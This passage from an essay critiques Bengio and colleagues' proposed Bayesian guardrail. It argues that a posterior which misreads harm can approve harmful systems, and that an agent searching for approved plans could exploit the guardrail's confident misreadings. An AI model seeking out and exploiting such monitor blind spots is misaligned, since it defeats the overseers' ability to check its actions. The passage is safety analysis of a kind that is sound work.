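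The posterior itself could also contain a misreading, in which case it doesn't matter how rare that misreading is among networks. The paper defines a dangerous system by the posterior's own estimate of the harm the system would cause. If the posterior equates harm with complaints and predicts few of them, a system that matches it perfectly has zero loss and doesn't count as dangerous, even if it harms users. Bengio and colleagues state separately that the guardrail works only if the posterior is good enough, but their theorem doesn't establish that it is. Their accuracy and safety arguments, which they present as holding independently, both need semantic coverage to protect against a misreading like this one.

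A fairer defence is that misreadings are not directed at any goal, so many would do no damage and others would make the guardrail too strict. This is probably true when the guardrail checks ordinary requests. It is less true when the guardrail supervises an agent that searches for plans it will approve, because the search can find plans that the guardrail misreads. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a separately trained agent could discover such loopholes, and he called a completely adversarial contest "hopeless". His solution is to train the agent and the guardrail together and keep the agent away from questions on which the guardrail is unsure. This should help with ambiguities that the system represents as uncertainty, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid questions on which the guardrail is confident of a wrong reading.
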